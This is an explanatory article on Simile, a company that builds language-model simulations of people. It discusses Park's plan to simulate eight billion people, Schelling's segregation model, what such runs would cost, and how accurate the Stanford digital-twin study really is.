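# The ambition to simulate all of humanity after Simile's $100 million raise

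## Simile, its $100 million round and the ideas behind it

Simile is a company in Palo Alto, California, that builds computer simulations of people. Its customers are mostly large companies, which question the simulated people before, or instead of, asking real ones. They ask, for example, whether someone would buy a product, find their way around a website or keep taking a medicine. Each simulated person is an agent, a simulated actor that perceives a situation, decides and acts. It runs on a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In February 2026 Simile announced that it had raised $100 million, and its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, says he eventually wants to simulate all eight billion people on Earth.

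SiliconANGLE (2026) names three founders, all computer scientists: Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein. The investment database Preqin dates the company to 2025 and lists a fourth founder, Lainie Yallen. Liang and Bernstein both supervised Park's doctorate at Stanford. Liang also led the Stanford group that coined the term "foundation model" for a model that isn't trained for one particular task and is then used for many.

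In 2023 the three and their colleagues had placed 25 language-model characters in a simulated town called Smallville. The idea of a company came from the people who wrote to them afterwards. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park recalled that social scientists wrote first, wanting to run their experiments on the system. He said executives and board members of very large companies followed, with questions about their markets they had no way to answer.

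Index Ventures led the February round, joined by Hanabi, A\*, Bain Capital Ventures and several well-known individuals, including the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li. In its announcement, *The Simulation Company*, Simile said it had already built "the first AI simulation of society", with agents based on real humans. It said it was developing a foundation model to predict human behaviour in any situation and at any scale, and that it expected "soon" to simulate entire worlds, with trillions of interacting decisions.

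The product is simpler than that. As Park described it on another podcast, Latent Space's *Simulation*, a customer names a population, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties. Simile recruits people from that population, collects data from them and builds a model of them. The customer then uses the model to run surveys or experiments. The agents interact with one another only in some uses, such as rehearsals of a company's earnings call.

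On 30 July 2026, within six months of the first round, Simile announced a second, which Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI* puts at more than $200 million, at a valuation of $2 billion. The investment firm Greenoaks led it, according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026).

### Schelling's checkerboard

Researchers simulated societies long before they could use language models to do it. In an agent-based model, many agents follow explicit rules and the researcher observes the resulting patterns. Park names the economist Thomas Schelling as an inspiration, and Schelling's model of segregation is still the usual introduction to the subject.

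In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked what happens to neighbourhoods when households choose freely where to live and care somewhat about the colour of their neighbours. He worked by hand, and wrote that a reader could repeat the exercise with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper. He placed 138 pieces of two sorts, stars and zeros, at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty.

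A piece's neighbours are the pieces on the eight squares around it. If a piece has *n* neighbours and *s* of them are of its own sort, it is content when *s*/*n* is at least some threshold *t*, which Schelling first set at one half. Discontented pieces move one at a time, each to the nearest empty square where it would be content, until every piece is content.

Schelling's rule never required more than half of a piece's neighbours to be of its own sort. On the opening board, an average of 46% of a star's neighbours were stars and 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros, about what chance would give, and 43 of the 138 pieces were discontented. By the time the pieces stopped moving, those averages had risen to four-fifths for stars and five-sixths for zeros, and the number of pieces with no neighbour of the other sort had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling replayed the same opening with the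 pieces moving in a different order, two-thirds of them ended up with no neighbour of the other sort.

The mechanism is a chain reaction. When a star leaves a mixed area, each star it neighbored has one fewer star nearby, and some of those stars fall below the threshold and leave too. In the area it joins, each nearby zero gains a star as a neighbor, and some of those zeros leave. Raising *t* strengthens the chain reaction because more pieces are discontented at the start, each mover settles among more of its own kind, and each move makes more of the content pieces discontented. Separation therefore rises steeply as the threshold goes from about 35% to 50%. Researchers call this emergence, a pattern that arises from interaction among a group's members and that nobody programmed into any one of them.

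Park describes the result more strongly than Schelling's paper does. On Latent Space he said that a very small preference makes a society segregate completely over time. Schelling found the separation "slight" when about a third of a piece's neighbours had to be like it, with like neighbours outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1. At one half, which is a mild preference not to be outnumbered but not a very small one, the separation became "striking" and the ratio passed 4 to 1.

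Park also presents Schelling's Nobel Prize as a reward for early simulation. *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda* (Hegselmann, 2017) gives a fuller account. The 2005 citation named Schelling's game theory of arms races and international security as well as the segregation models, and the academy's longer explanation mentioned the models only under "Other contributions". The social psychologist James Sakoda had also described a version of the checkerboard model before Schelling, in his 1949 dissertation. He published a more general model in 1971, one issue before Schelling's appeared in the same journal.

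Schelling's model establishes much less about actual cities than its fame suggests. He deliberately left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he conceded that his own subject might deserve only third place behind them on moral grounds. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) explains that the model shows that preferences alone could segregate a city, not that they do. A notebook page, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America came about.

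The outcome also depends on details of the rules that a reader might overlook. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compares 54 versions of the rules, all inspired by variations in published research. Some versions have no phase transition (a point at which the whole board switches from one kind of pattern to another), some have one and some have two.

A lesser-known variant of Schelling's model matters more for Simile than the famous version. In it, each piece needed three neighbours of its own sort, rather than a given share, and neighbours of the other sort counted the same as empty squares. The board ended up about as segregated as one of the boards where every piece needed half its neighbours to be like it. Just over 75% of neighbours were alike, and 38% of the pieces had no unlike neighbour. Two different motives had produced nearly the same pattern, and Schelling concluded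 that one can't usually infer what individuals want from the pattern they make together. The same problem arises when validating a simulation against what real people did, because the totals may match even if the simulated people have different motives from the real ones.

### A language model in place of the rule

Stars and zeros capture very little about a person. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), which presents a simulator with language-model agents, says that the agents in older systems typically run on simplistic functions that miss the complexity of human thinking. Park makes the same criticism of his predecessors' red and blue dots, and his remedy is to keep Schelling's method but use richer agents.

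The change can be very small. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes a Schelling model in which a language model takes over only the step where an agent works out which neighbours are like itself. The test for contentment and the rule for moving stay the same, so any difference in the result comes from that substitution.

A bolder version would let the language model make the whole decision. The researcher describes a household and its street in ordinary words and asks the model whether the household moves. An agent built this way can talk to the family next door before it decides, and it can respond to events the researcher never planned for. If the city introduced a rent subsidy, Schelling's pieces would move as before because their rule doesn't include rent, but a language-model agent would respond to the news, perhaps sensibly.

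The main advantage of Schelling's pieces over human beings was that the reason for each choice was visible, and language-model agents lose that advantage. When one of Schelling's stars moves, anyone can count its neighbours to see why, and can change *t* from a half to a third to see exactly how much the threshold mattered. A language model's choice comes from a calculation over billions of learned numbers, none of which is labelled as a motive, such as wanting to avoid being outnumbered. The agent will give a reason if asked, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the choice. Researchers can still alter the description of the street and see whether the answer changes, which is roughly how psychologists have to study people.

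It also means that richer behaviour is not evidence of more human behaviour. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports a Schelling-like world with language-model agents and acknowledges that all the agents within a run were alike. Its results describe only language models until someone puts human participants through the same situation and compares them, which the paper identifies as the crucial next step.

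### Whom an agent stands for

Agents also differ in whom they represent, and the coverage of Simile mixes the cases up.

A digital twin is an agent built from data about one real person and meant to answer or act as that person would. Index Ventures' *Life, the Universe, and Simile* describes Simile's product this way, saying that the company works with real people and models how each of them lives and makes decisions. A generated profile describes a plausible person who does not exist, such as Turing Post's example of a 35-year-old teacher in Ohio, and a language model then acts out that person. These profiles are easy to produce in large numbers, since a program can keep combining lists of occupations, backgrounds and personality traits. Other agents, such as Schelling's stars and zeros and the interchangeable agents of *The Emergence of Altruism*, do not represent any person, real or imagined.

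The difference determines what would count as a mistake. If a digital twin predicts that a person would stop taking their medicine, a researcher can ask that person. The teacher in Ohio represents nobody, so a researcher can only check whether the combined answers of a thousand such profiles match those of a thousand real teachers. Schelling's variant with the indifferent pieces shows that matching the overall pattern may prove little.

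The Next Web reported on Simile under a subheading about surveying people who do not exist, although the agents were based on data from real consumers. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), a Chinese article on the industry, makes the opposite mistake when it describes the 8.3 billion generated profiles of a research project called MatrAIx as amounting to a mirror image of all humanity in digital space. Those profiles describe invented people, so they do not mirror the real population, even though they match it in number.

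The term "digital twin" only partly describes Simile's practice. Park said on Latent Space that the company always trains two models, one for individuals and one for populations. The population model's answers are estimates about a group and need not correspond to any one person.

Park objects that generated profiles can only bring out what a language model already contains. He argued that simulation would be a solved problem if that knowledge were correct and complete, but that in his experience it lacks the small, particular facts about people that someone has to go out and collect. Park has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells the alternative, but outsiders can test it by comparing both kinds of agent with the same real population.

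### Prediction and simulation

Much of Park's case for the company depends on the difference between prediction and simulation. He uses "prediction" to mean a statement of what will happen, whereas a simulation shows what would happen if somebody took a particular action. He told Latent Space that an executive gains little from hearing that sales will collapse in two quarters, because the executive wants to know what to do now to prevent it.

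His business example is a carmaker about to launch an electric model. A campaign might sell the electric car very well but also change how buyers see the company's petrol cars, so that total sales fall. A forecast of electric sales alone would miss this. His grander example comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which scientists foresee the fall of a galactic empire and 30,000 years of disorder after it. They calculate a way to shorten the disorder to 1,000 years, starting with their own exile to a remote planet, a step nobody would have guessed. Here the user sets a goal, and the simulation has to try a great many versions of X and rank them to find a way to reach it.

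The distinction is real, but Simile doesn't keep to it. In its February announcement, Simile promises a model that "predicts human behavior". One of the company's early boasts, which Park made to Bloomberg according to SiliconANGLE, was that it had forecast eight out of ten analysts' questions on a simulated earnings call. Simulation in Park's sense also raises the question of accuracy, because "If you cut the price, sales will rise" is a conditional forecast, and a ranking of a thousand possible actions is a thousand such forecasts.

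Park told Sequoia Capital that some simulations converge, meaning they reach much the same outcome despite small errors in the agents. He gave the example of networks, where a few members reliably end up with far more links than the rest. He said others diverge, such as simulations of elections and the outbreak of the First World War. For those, he would run the simulation a hundred times and report how often each outcome appears. This measures how much the results vary from run to run, but it can't reveal an error that all hundred runs share, such as agents who are all a little too reasonable.

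Conditional forecasts are also harder to check than plain ones, which can be compared with what happened once the forecast date arrives. The carmaker can observe sales with the campaign or without it, but not both. Park said the world is the standard of truth, "but it happens once." The closest substitute for observing both outcomes is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. Park considers trials perhaps the most important data his company collects, ahead of interviews and purchase records, because they record how people behaved both with and without the condition being tested.

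## Park's proposal to simulate eight billion people

In posts and interviews between February and August 2026, Park gave partial descriptions of his plan to simulate everyone alive, and they are not entirely consistent.

### What Park has said

Park introduced the company on X on 12 February, calling the simulation of human behaviour "one of the most consequential and technically difficult problems of our time". He named investors in the post but did not say how many people Simile aimed to simulate. He gave a figure the same day in *Something Mini is Coming, Anthropic's $20B Round, Ackman's Meta Move* (2026), an episode of the technology talk show TBPN, when a host asked whether the company was short of computing power or of data. Park said that Simile modelled hundreds of thousands of people, that its customers wanted millions, and that the eventual goal was to ask "what would it mean if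 we can create simulations of 8 billion people". He named data and efficient computing as the open questions. When TBPN posted the clip the next day, Simile's account jokingly replied that its roadmap was Earth in the first half of the year and Mars in the second.

Park was firmer in March, when he said in Nature's *The first 'AI societies' are taking shape*, "The ambition here is to truly create a simulation with eight billion people." He called surveys the first stage and said the next steps would involve agents talking to one another. In a 10 March essay, *Simulation: The Next Frontier for AI*, Liang listed "How do we simulate eight billion people over a year?" among the company's research problems.

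In June, Park told Sequoia Capital that he hoped to build a "CERN of human society", referring to the European laboratory where thousands of physicists share one enormous particle accelerator. Simulations are quick today, he said, but he could imagine one that took "$100 million to run once, and could take many months to run". It would answer a fundamental question about society, he said, such as when bank runs happen, how nations might act together on climate change, what signals precede the collapse of a democracy or how money originated.

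Park also repeated Liang's remark that great science often starts with a new measurement, as it did with the Hubble telescope, and that simulation could do the same for society. The comparison is too generous. Unlike a telescope, which collects light from real galaxies, a simulation works out the consequences of a model. In Park's plan, Simile does the measuring earlier, when it interviews people and runs experiments on them.

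In August, the $100 million run was a listed topic on *Simile CEO* (2026), an episode of the venture capital podcast 20VC, under the heading "We Will Pay $100M for a Single Query on Some Models". On Latent Space the same month, Park said he and his co-founders like to imagine stepping into a time machine and looking back from the future. He then asked whether "5 years, 10 years into the future" they could have a simulation of eight billion people living on Earth, but he set no deadline or milestones. He said simulation today feels like language models did in the days of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, already useful but with a lot of progress to come.

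Park does not commit in any of these remarks to copying every living person. Latent Space's introduction to the interview refers to "8 Billion Digital Twins of every living human", which is a much stronger promise than a simulation of eight billion people. Such a simulation needs only a population of the right size and make-up, and Simile could fill most of it with estimated people.

The two versions would have very different uses. A campaign could use a simulated crowd of the right make-up to find out which groups respond to a message, but with a twin of every voter it could test the message on each voter's twin before sending it. In a longer version of its launch text than the one it published in February, Simile warns that simulators can help society "or be used to manipulate it", and promises consent, privacy-preserving methods and safeguards against misuse.

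### From a model to a world

Park told Latent Space that Simile plans to train a model of human behaviour, build agents on it, then let the agents interact, and eventually put them in a rich environment.

The model comes first because Park thinks ordinary language models were trained on the wrong material. Text from the web records much more of what people say than of what they do. He told Sequoia Capital that as general models grow, they keep improving at problems with a right answer, but their ability to imitate people has more or less levelled off.

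Simile collects other material to make up for this. In interviews, it asks people for their life stories, including childhood memories and first loves, because such details turn out to be informative in ways nobody can predict. It also gathers records of behaviour, such as purchases. When a Latent Space host asked which social network's data he most wanted, Park leaned towards Facebook, where he thinks people are less guarded than on LinkedIn or Twitter. Simile also runs randomised trials with real stakes. Participants might shop in an experimental online store and then receive what they bought, because otherwise the trial would only record what people say they would buy.

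Simile has already taken this first step. It trains its own models on such data and sells access to them. Park also claimed on Latent Space to have an "early glimpse of scaling law", meaning that the models get better at simulating people by predictable amounts as the company adds human data and computing power.

A scaling law would be valuable if Simile has one. Researchers who study language models typically fit a curve such as

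E = E₀ + aC^(−b)

where E is the model's error, C is the amount of computing or data, and a and b are constants estimated from small models. E₀ is the error that no amount of training removes. For a model of people, E₀ is above zero because people don't answer the same question the same way twice. The exponent b determines whether growth is worth paying for. If b is 0.3, ten times the data halves the removable error. If b is 0.1, ten times the data cuts it by only a fifth.

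One of the hosts said they needed to see the curve. Park didn't offer one, and Simile hasn't published one, so outsiders don't know b or what the error measures. Even a steep curve for single answers wouldn't show whether a million such agents behave like a million people when they talk to one another.

The second step is to build agents on the model, which Simile also does, by the hundred thousand. As evidence of their quality, Park cites the Stanford study in which agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. He says the company can reuse an agent across studies because traits such as risk tolerance hardly change, but he concedes that other facts, such as how often someone visited CVS last week, go out of date. A simulation of a full year would therefore have to update its agents as the year went on.

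Interaction, the third step, exists on a small scale. The 25 residents of Smallville interacted with one another, and Simile's agents play the analysts and executives in rehearsals of earnings calls. The simulated environment is even more limited. An agent can browse a website or click through a design mock-up, as agents did for the investment company Wealthfront. Simulating a bank run requires much more. Depositors withdraw their money partly because they see or expect others doing so, and the bank fails when its cash runs out, so the simulation needs balances, opening hours, news reports, a central bank and some account of who hears about the queue outside the branch. Park told TBPN that anyone who wants to simulate the whole world has to model the environment as well as the people. He hasn't described how Simile would build such an environment for the planet.

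Errors that are harmless in a survey become more serious once agents influence one another. Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile compares simulated answers with real ones by their total variation distance. This is calculated by taking the difference between the shares of real and simulated people who give each answer, ignoring its sign, adding up the differences and halving the sum. The result is the fraction of simulated people who would have to switch answers for the two populations to match. Park considers a distance below 0.15 quite strong evidence for making a decision.

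If half the public supports a policy and the simulation shows 64% support, the distance is 0.14 and the simulation passes. A company choosing between a popular product and an unpopular one could accept that error. Among eight billion agents, however, a distance of 0.15 would give 1.2 billion the wrong position, and each of them would then talk to neighbours, vote or withdraw savings.

### Sixteen billion hours of interviews

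Each participant in the Stanford study gave a two-hour interview. Interviewing everyone on Earth for that long would take 16 billion hours. A full-time interviewer works about 2,000 hours a year, so eight million interviewers would need one year to finish, and 800,000 would need ten years.

Simile can shorten the interviews. Park told Sequoia Capital that the company is training an automated interviewer to learn as much as possible about a person in as little time as possible, giving 15 minutes as an example. That would reduce the total to two billion hours and remove most of the interviewers' wages. People would still have to agree to be interviewed and find the time.

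Recruitment is the tighter limit. Park said in August that Simile collects data on tens of thousands of people every week. At 50,000 a week, reaching eight billion people would take about 3,000 years. Finishing in ten years would require more than 15 million people a week, about 300 times as many. Roughly 2.5 million people are born each week, so at its present pace Simile falls further behind. Its partnerships with survey panels reach tens of millions of people, at most around 1% of humanity. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and the youngest cannot yet tell a life story.

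Simile could use existing records instead of interviews. Shops, banks and social networks already hold data on billions of people, and Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile's clients ask how they could use theirs, giving CVS's 90 million customers as an example. These records would cover many more people, but using them would be harder to reconcile with the consent that Simile emphasises. People who join a panel know that the company will build an agent to represent them, whereas shoppers don't expect this when they buy cough syrup.

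Some people also leave few records. Shaastra, the magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, notes that computational social science relies on real-world data and that some populations have not been modelled at all. Simile could estimate such people from others with similar recorded traits, but the estimates would be least reliable where there is no data to check them against. Within five or ten years, then, the simulation Park describes could contain twins of millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, and estimates of the remaining billions.

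### The price of a simulated day

Suppose that each of eight billion agents makes 100 decisions a day. Suppose also that each decision uses 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average, that language models read and write. A simulated day then uses

8 × 10⁹ agents × 100 decisions × 1,000 tokens = 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

At $0.10 per million tokens, the day costs $80 million. The total is proportional to the price, which varies enormously between small models and the most capable ones. Model providers tend to charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, so a realistic price is a blend of the two.

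| Blended price per million tokens | One simulated day | One simulated year | Simulated time that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $8 million | $2.9 billion | 12½ days |
| $0.10 | $80 million | $29 billion | 30 hours |
| $1 | $800 million | $292 billion | 3 hours |
| $10 | $8 billion | $2.9 trillion | 18 minutes |

At ten cents per million tokens, Park's $100 million pays for a day and a quarter of simulation. Simulating the year in Liang's question on the same budget would require a price of about a thirtieth of a cent per million tokens.

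The run would also need more than 900,000 chips to simulate a year in six months, assuming one chip running a small model processes 20,000 tokens a second. At that pace, the simulation would have to process about 18.5 billion tokens a second. That many chips would fill a very large data centre. Park told Latent Space that he expects simulations to fill an entire data centre within ten years.

A thousand tokens per decision is also a low estimate. A two-hour interview at 150 words a minute is 18,000 words, or about 24,000 tokens. If each agent reread its person's interview before every decision, it would use 25 times as many tokens, and simulating the day would cost $2 billion at ten cents per million tokens. Simile therefore has a reason to train the model on what it learns about people, so that agents don't need to reread the interviews. Park gives a different argument for training, that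 instructions alone can't teach a model how people really behave.

Conversations between agents make the simulation more expensive, but by less than one might fear, because real people speak to a limited number of others. One of the Latent Space hosts worried about the millions of conversations that would result from thousands of agents talking to thousands of others. If everyone on Earth spoke to everyone else, there would be 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs. But if each agent talks to ten people a day, doubling the population doubles the number of conversations rather than quadrupling it. Huxiu still lists the rising cost of complicated interactions among the industry's main obstacles, with reason, since every conversation gives both agents more to remember and reread.

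The other host argued that a simulation could be worth paying for, since studies of real people are expensive too and a company about to spend $100 million on a decision can afford a few million to test it. Park replied that the long-term value lies in better decisions, which can save or earn a company hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Earlier in the interview, Park had said of a simulation that would solve climate change, "I would raise the money right now just to run that."

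Even $29 billion would be a bargain for that. But Park describes climate change as a problem of many actors with competing incentives, and a simulation that found a good agreement would not give any government a reason to sign it. In the same interview, he gave a different reason to use simulation. Discussing a basic income study funded by Sam Altman, he said that a trial takes five years and $40 million and yields one finding, whereas a simulation can run many times instantly. But the $100 million simulation he proposes would take months and cost more than the trial.

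The simulation would also be hard to repeat, because the hundred runs that Park recommends for questions whose outcome could go either way would cost $10 billion. Whether a bank run starts or a democracy collapses seems to be such a question, since a rumour or a single resignation can change the outcome.

### Cheaper designs

Researchers have already run very large simulations by giving each agent less to do. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that simulates one billion agents, equal to about an eighth of the world's population. Roemmele writes in *China's Breakthrough in Simulating Earth-Scale Societies with One Billion AI Agents* that the system uses full language models only for complex interactions and leaves the rest to small distilled models, which learn to imitate a large model's answers.

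A newer system from the University of Hong Kong, S²-MAS, has profiles of 500 million households that draw on real survey data. *Persona Simulation Scales to 500 Million Households* (Voss, 2026) reports that the researchers ran 12 million agents through 24 simulated months in under four hours. Each agent's finances changed once a month, which makes 288 million updates, or about 20,000 a second. At that rate, it would take 15 months to simulate one day in which eight billion agents each made 100 decisions, or 800 billion in total.

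The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of a simulation's size. Simulating a billion agents that each make one decision takes less computation than simulating ten million agents that each make 100 decisions a day for two days.

The most obvious way to save money is to simulate a sample. One agent for every thousand people would mean eight million agents. At ten cents per million tokens, a simulated day would cost $80,000 and a year $29 million. Questions about totals would lose little accuracy, because a random sample of eight million estimates the share of people who hold an opinion to within about 0.04 percentage points. Park told Latent Space that customers who ask for more agents want enough to pick out any small group that interests them, rather than more statistical precision.

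But sampling removes almost all of a person's relationships. If someone has 150 acquaintances, a sample of one in a thousand contains on average 0.15 of them. The researcher has to invent new friendships among the remaining agents, and these determine how fast a rumour or a panic spreads. A bank run depends on who hears what from whom, so a simulation of one would rely on a guess about the part that matters most.

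Using simple rules for habits would also save money, since most of a person's hundred daily decisions are routine, such as getting up, taking the usual train and buying the usual bread. If a language model handled only one decision in a hundred, eight billion agents would cost $800,000 a day at the ten-cent price, or $292 million a year. But it is hard to tell in advance which decision will be the unusual one. Withdrawing cash, for example, is normally a habit, but not on the first day of a bank run.

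Liang's answer is what he calls multi-scale models, which simulate both the large movements of a population and the details of individual lives. He doesn't explain the design in detail. A simulation of a bank run might represent most of the world with a few equations for trade and interest rates, and use language models only for the depositors, the bank's managers and the regulators. That would probably be the sensible way to study a bank run, and it would use far fewer than eight billion agents.

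All of these designs bring Park's run within reach of his budget by having somebody decide in advance which people or choices don't matter. This is ordinary good practice for many questions in social science, and Schelling did it when he represented people as stars and zeros. But it weakens the case for simulating everyone, which rests on the hope that the simulation will reveal effects nobody thought to look for.

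### How commentators received it

Investors have been the most enthusiastic. Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026), published with the second funding round, says that organisations increasingly use simulations to model whole systems of customers, competitors, regulators and markets interacting over time. It names four customers but does not describe any such system. Fei-Fei Li, who also invested in the company, wrote on X of "massive research opportunities with immediate application". The AI researcher Yann Dubois called the problem interesting and useful, and thought this team could solve it if anyone could.

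Interviewers mostly accepted the ambition without question. Sonya Huang, who spoke to Park for Sequoia Capital, thought simulation might change politics for good. Everyone has an agenda when they predict what a policy will do, she said, so "why don't we just run the simulation?" A simulation would help where people disagree about a policy's consequences. But many political disputes are about what people want, and opponents who distrust each other's forecasts would soon argue over who built the agents. Park told Latent Space that Simile has not worked deeply in politics yet and wants safeguards in place first.

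The hosts of TBPN wondered whether very accurate predictions would make life boring, like reading the last page of a book first. Park replied with a line from the Oracle in *The Matrix*, who says that people have already made their decisions and are here to understand them. He said he most values the log that a simulation leaves, because it lets people trace how society arrived at an outcome. The log would show which agent heard a rumour from whom, but the agent's reasons for believing it would be as hard to explain as any other output of a language model.

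Turing Post, which admires the research and has followed it since Smallville, says that Simile can't simulate eight billion people today and that the company's best evidence is much narrower. In its view, Simile has shown that simulated populations can screen ideas, reproduce some research on humans and help decide what is worth testing in a live experiment. In April 2026, the Hungarian site Qubit.hu also covered the idea of AI copies of eight billion people.

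Gizmodo's *An AI Company Apparently Inspired by 'the Sims' Wants to Revolutionize Public Opinion Research* mocks a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Simile. In the profile, a CVS executive reported learning from simulated customers that people don't consider it a chore to give their pets medicine. "Huge if true," Gizmodo remarked. The article doesn't mention the plan to simulate eight billion people, and the finding's dullness doesn't suggest it is wrong, since much real market research is just as dull. But the example does show that the company's everyday work is far from predicting the fall of a democracy.

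Huxiu raises a more serious objection. It argues that the industry has no common standard of accuracy, and that reproducing the past doesn't show that a model can predict the future. It cites Aaru, a rival of Simile's, which got the 2024 American presidential election wrong. A past event may be in a language model's training data, so the model can reproduce the outcome without modelling the people involved. The fair test is a forecast that the company records before the event. Simile can do that every quarter with earnings calls, but bank runs and democratic collapses happen less regularly, and the famous ones are probably all in the training data.

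## Digital twins of real individuals, tested at Stanford and Columbia

A researcher can test a digital twin by asking it and the person it represents the same questions and counting the matching answers, whereas nobody can check a simulated collapse of democracy this year. The 85% that Park cites comes from such a comparison, which he ran with more than a thousand Americans before he founded Simile.

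*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) first reported that figure. The November 2026 revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, repeats the analysis with a newer language model and includes several measures on which the twins do much worse than one would expect from the 85% figure.

### Two hours with an automated interviewer

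The survey firm Bovitz recruited the participants from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region, race, education and party. Participants earned $60 for the interview and a first round of questionnaires, $30 for a second round two weeks later, and up to $10 from games in each round. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round in the summer of 2024, and 1,052 of them finished the second. The group only roughly resembles the adult population. About 2% had not finished high school, against a target of nearly 11%, and 35% were Democrats, against a target of 27%.

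An automated interviewer called Isabella spoke with each participant for about two hours. The team borrowed its script, slightly shortened, from the American Voices Project, a study in which people across the United States describe their lives at length. Because the questions came from other researchers, the team couldn't tailor the interview to the tests that followed. Isabella first asked for the participant's life story, with about ten minutes allowed for it, then about family, neighbourhood, work, health, the police, race, politics, religion and debts.

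After each answer, a language model decided whether to move on or ask a follow-up question. If someone said they had loved nature as a child in New Hampshire, the model might ask which trails they remembered. On average, it added 82 follow-ups to the 99 scripted questions, and participants spoke about 6,500 words.

Participants then answered a standard personality questionnaire and the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Comparing the two rounds showed how often people gave the same answers.

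### A transcript in a prompt

For each twin, the researchers give the language model the person's whole transcript, instruct it to answer exactly as that person would, and add up to four questions with their answer options. The model is the same for every twin, and only the transcript changes.

The first version ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and needed more than the transcripts. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* describes how the team also had a language model comment on each transcript as an economist or a social psychologist might, for example by noting that the person avoids risks. The twin received these notes along with the transcript. For the 2026 results, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped the notes because they no longer made a difference.

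To find out what the interview contributes, the team built five twins of every participant. The first received only the participant's age, gender, race, ideology and party. The second received a short self-description, the third the questionnaire answers, the fourth the interview, and the fifth both the interview and the questionnaire answers. No twin received the answer it had to predict. For personality, the researchers withheld every statement about the trait being predicted.

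They also stopped scoring 27 GSS questions that the interview had asked in nearly the same words, such as whether the participant owned their home. That left 150.

### What 85% means

On the GSS, a twin scores a point only if it picks exactly the option that the person picked. In the 2024 paper, the twins matched about 69% of the answers that participants had first given. The participants themselves, asked again two weeks later, matched about 81%. Normalised accuracy is the first figure divided by the second:

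normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy ÷ person's own consistency = 0.69 ÷ 0.81 = 0.85

It is fair to divide by the participants' consistency because people misread questions, or have no firm opinion and pick a different option next time, and a twin can't be expected to predict that. But the ratio sounds better than the raw accuracy. Without the 27 near-duplicates, the same GPT-4o twins have a raw accuracy of 65.6% against a consistency of 79.5%, which the paper reports as a normalised accuracy of 83%. This means that on 150 questions, the average participant repeated 119 answers, and the twin got 98 right and 52 wrong.

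The ratio also hides how many answers anyone could get right without a twin. Giving every participant the most common answer to each question matches 59.3% of their answers, or 89 out of 150. Dividing that by 79.5% gives a normalised accuracy of 75% for a method that contains no information about anybody. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from 75% to 100%, and a stricter score would measure how far a twin gets along it:

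share of possible gain = (*a* − *m*) ÷ (*c* − *m*)

where *a* is the twin's accuracy, *m* the accuracy of the most common answer and *c* the person's consistency. For the GPT-4o interview twins this is (65.6 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or 31%. The table applies the same formula to the newer model.

| What the model receives | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Normalised accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Share of possible gain, Opus 5.5 |
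|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model: most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% | 76% | 2% |
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% | 77% | 6% |
| Questionnaire answers | 64.9% | 69.3% | 88% | 49% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 88% | 50% |
| Interview and questionnaires | 68.3% | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

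Twins built only from demographics predict a person's answers hardly better than guessing the most common answer, which is a problem for anyone who describes a plausible person in a line or two and asks a model to play the part. Data about the actual person helps a great deal. The kind of data matters less, since twins built from questionnaire answers did as well as those built from a two-hour interview about the person's life. The two sources do contain partly different information. Interviews helped more with facts about a person's life and questionnaires more with attitudes, and twins built from both did best in every section of the survey.

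The interviews help partly because they already contain some of the answers. Park and colleagues had a language model search 200 transcripts for the answers to the scored questions. About 10% of the answers were stated outright, and about 40% were either stated or implied. For example, someone who mentions having been on disability for 17 years implies that they have no supervisor at work. For political attitudes, about 25% of the answers were stated or implied.

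Much shorter interviews may be enough. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview's questions and answers, accuracy on the GSS fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This is encouraging for Park's plan to interview people in 15 minutes, although the remaining 20% came from throughout a two-hour conversation, while the topics of a short interview have to be chosen in advance.

The twins' 85% score is for GSS questions about opinions and facts, each with a handful of options, so it doesn't mean that they predict 85% of what a person does. A high score on a question may also not reflect any ability to tell individuals apart. One question is whether a policeman may strike a citizen who has said vulgar and obscene things to him. The GPT-4o twins were right for 94% of participants, which gave them a normalised accuracy of 100%. But they matched most participants by answering no, as nearly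 everybody does, and couldn't identify the exceptions. The correlation between their answers and the participants' was −0.01.

The ratio can exceed 100%. The GPT-4o twins scored 105% on whether participants have a supervisor, because they matched the participants' first answers more often than the participants did when retested. A longer gap before the retest would raise the scores further even if the twins stayed the same, because people's answers change over the years, which would lower the consistency in the denominator.

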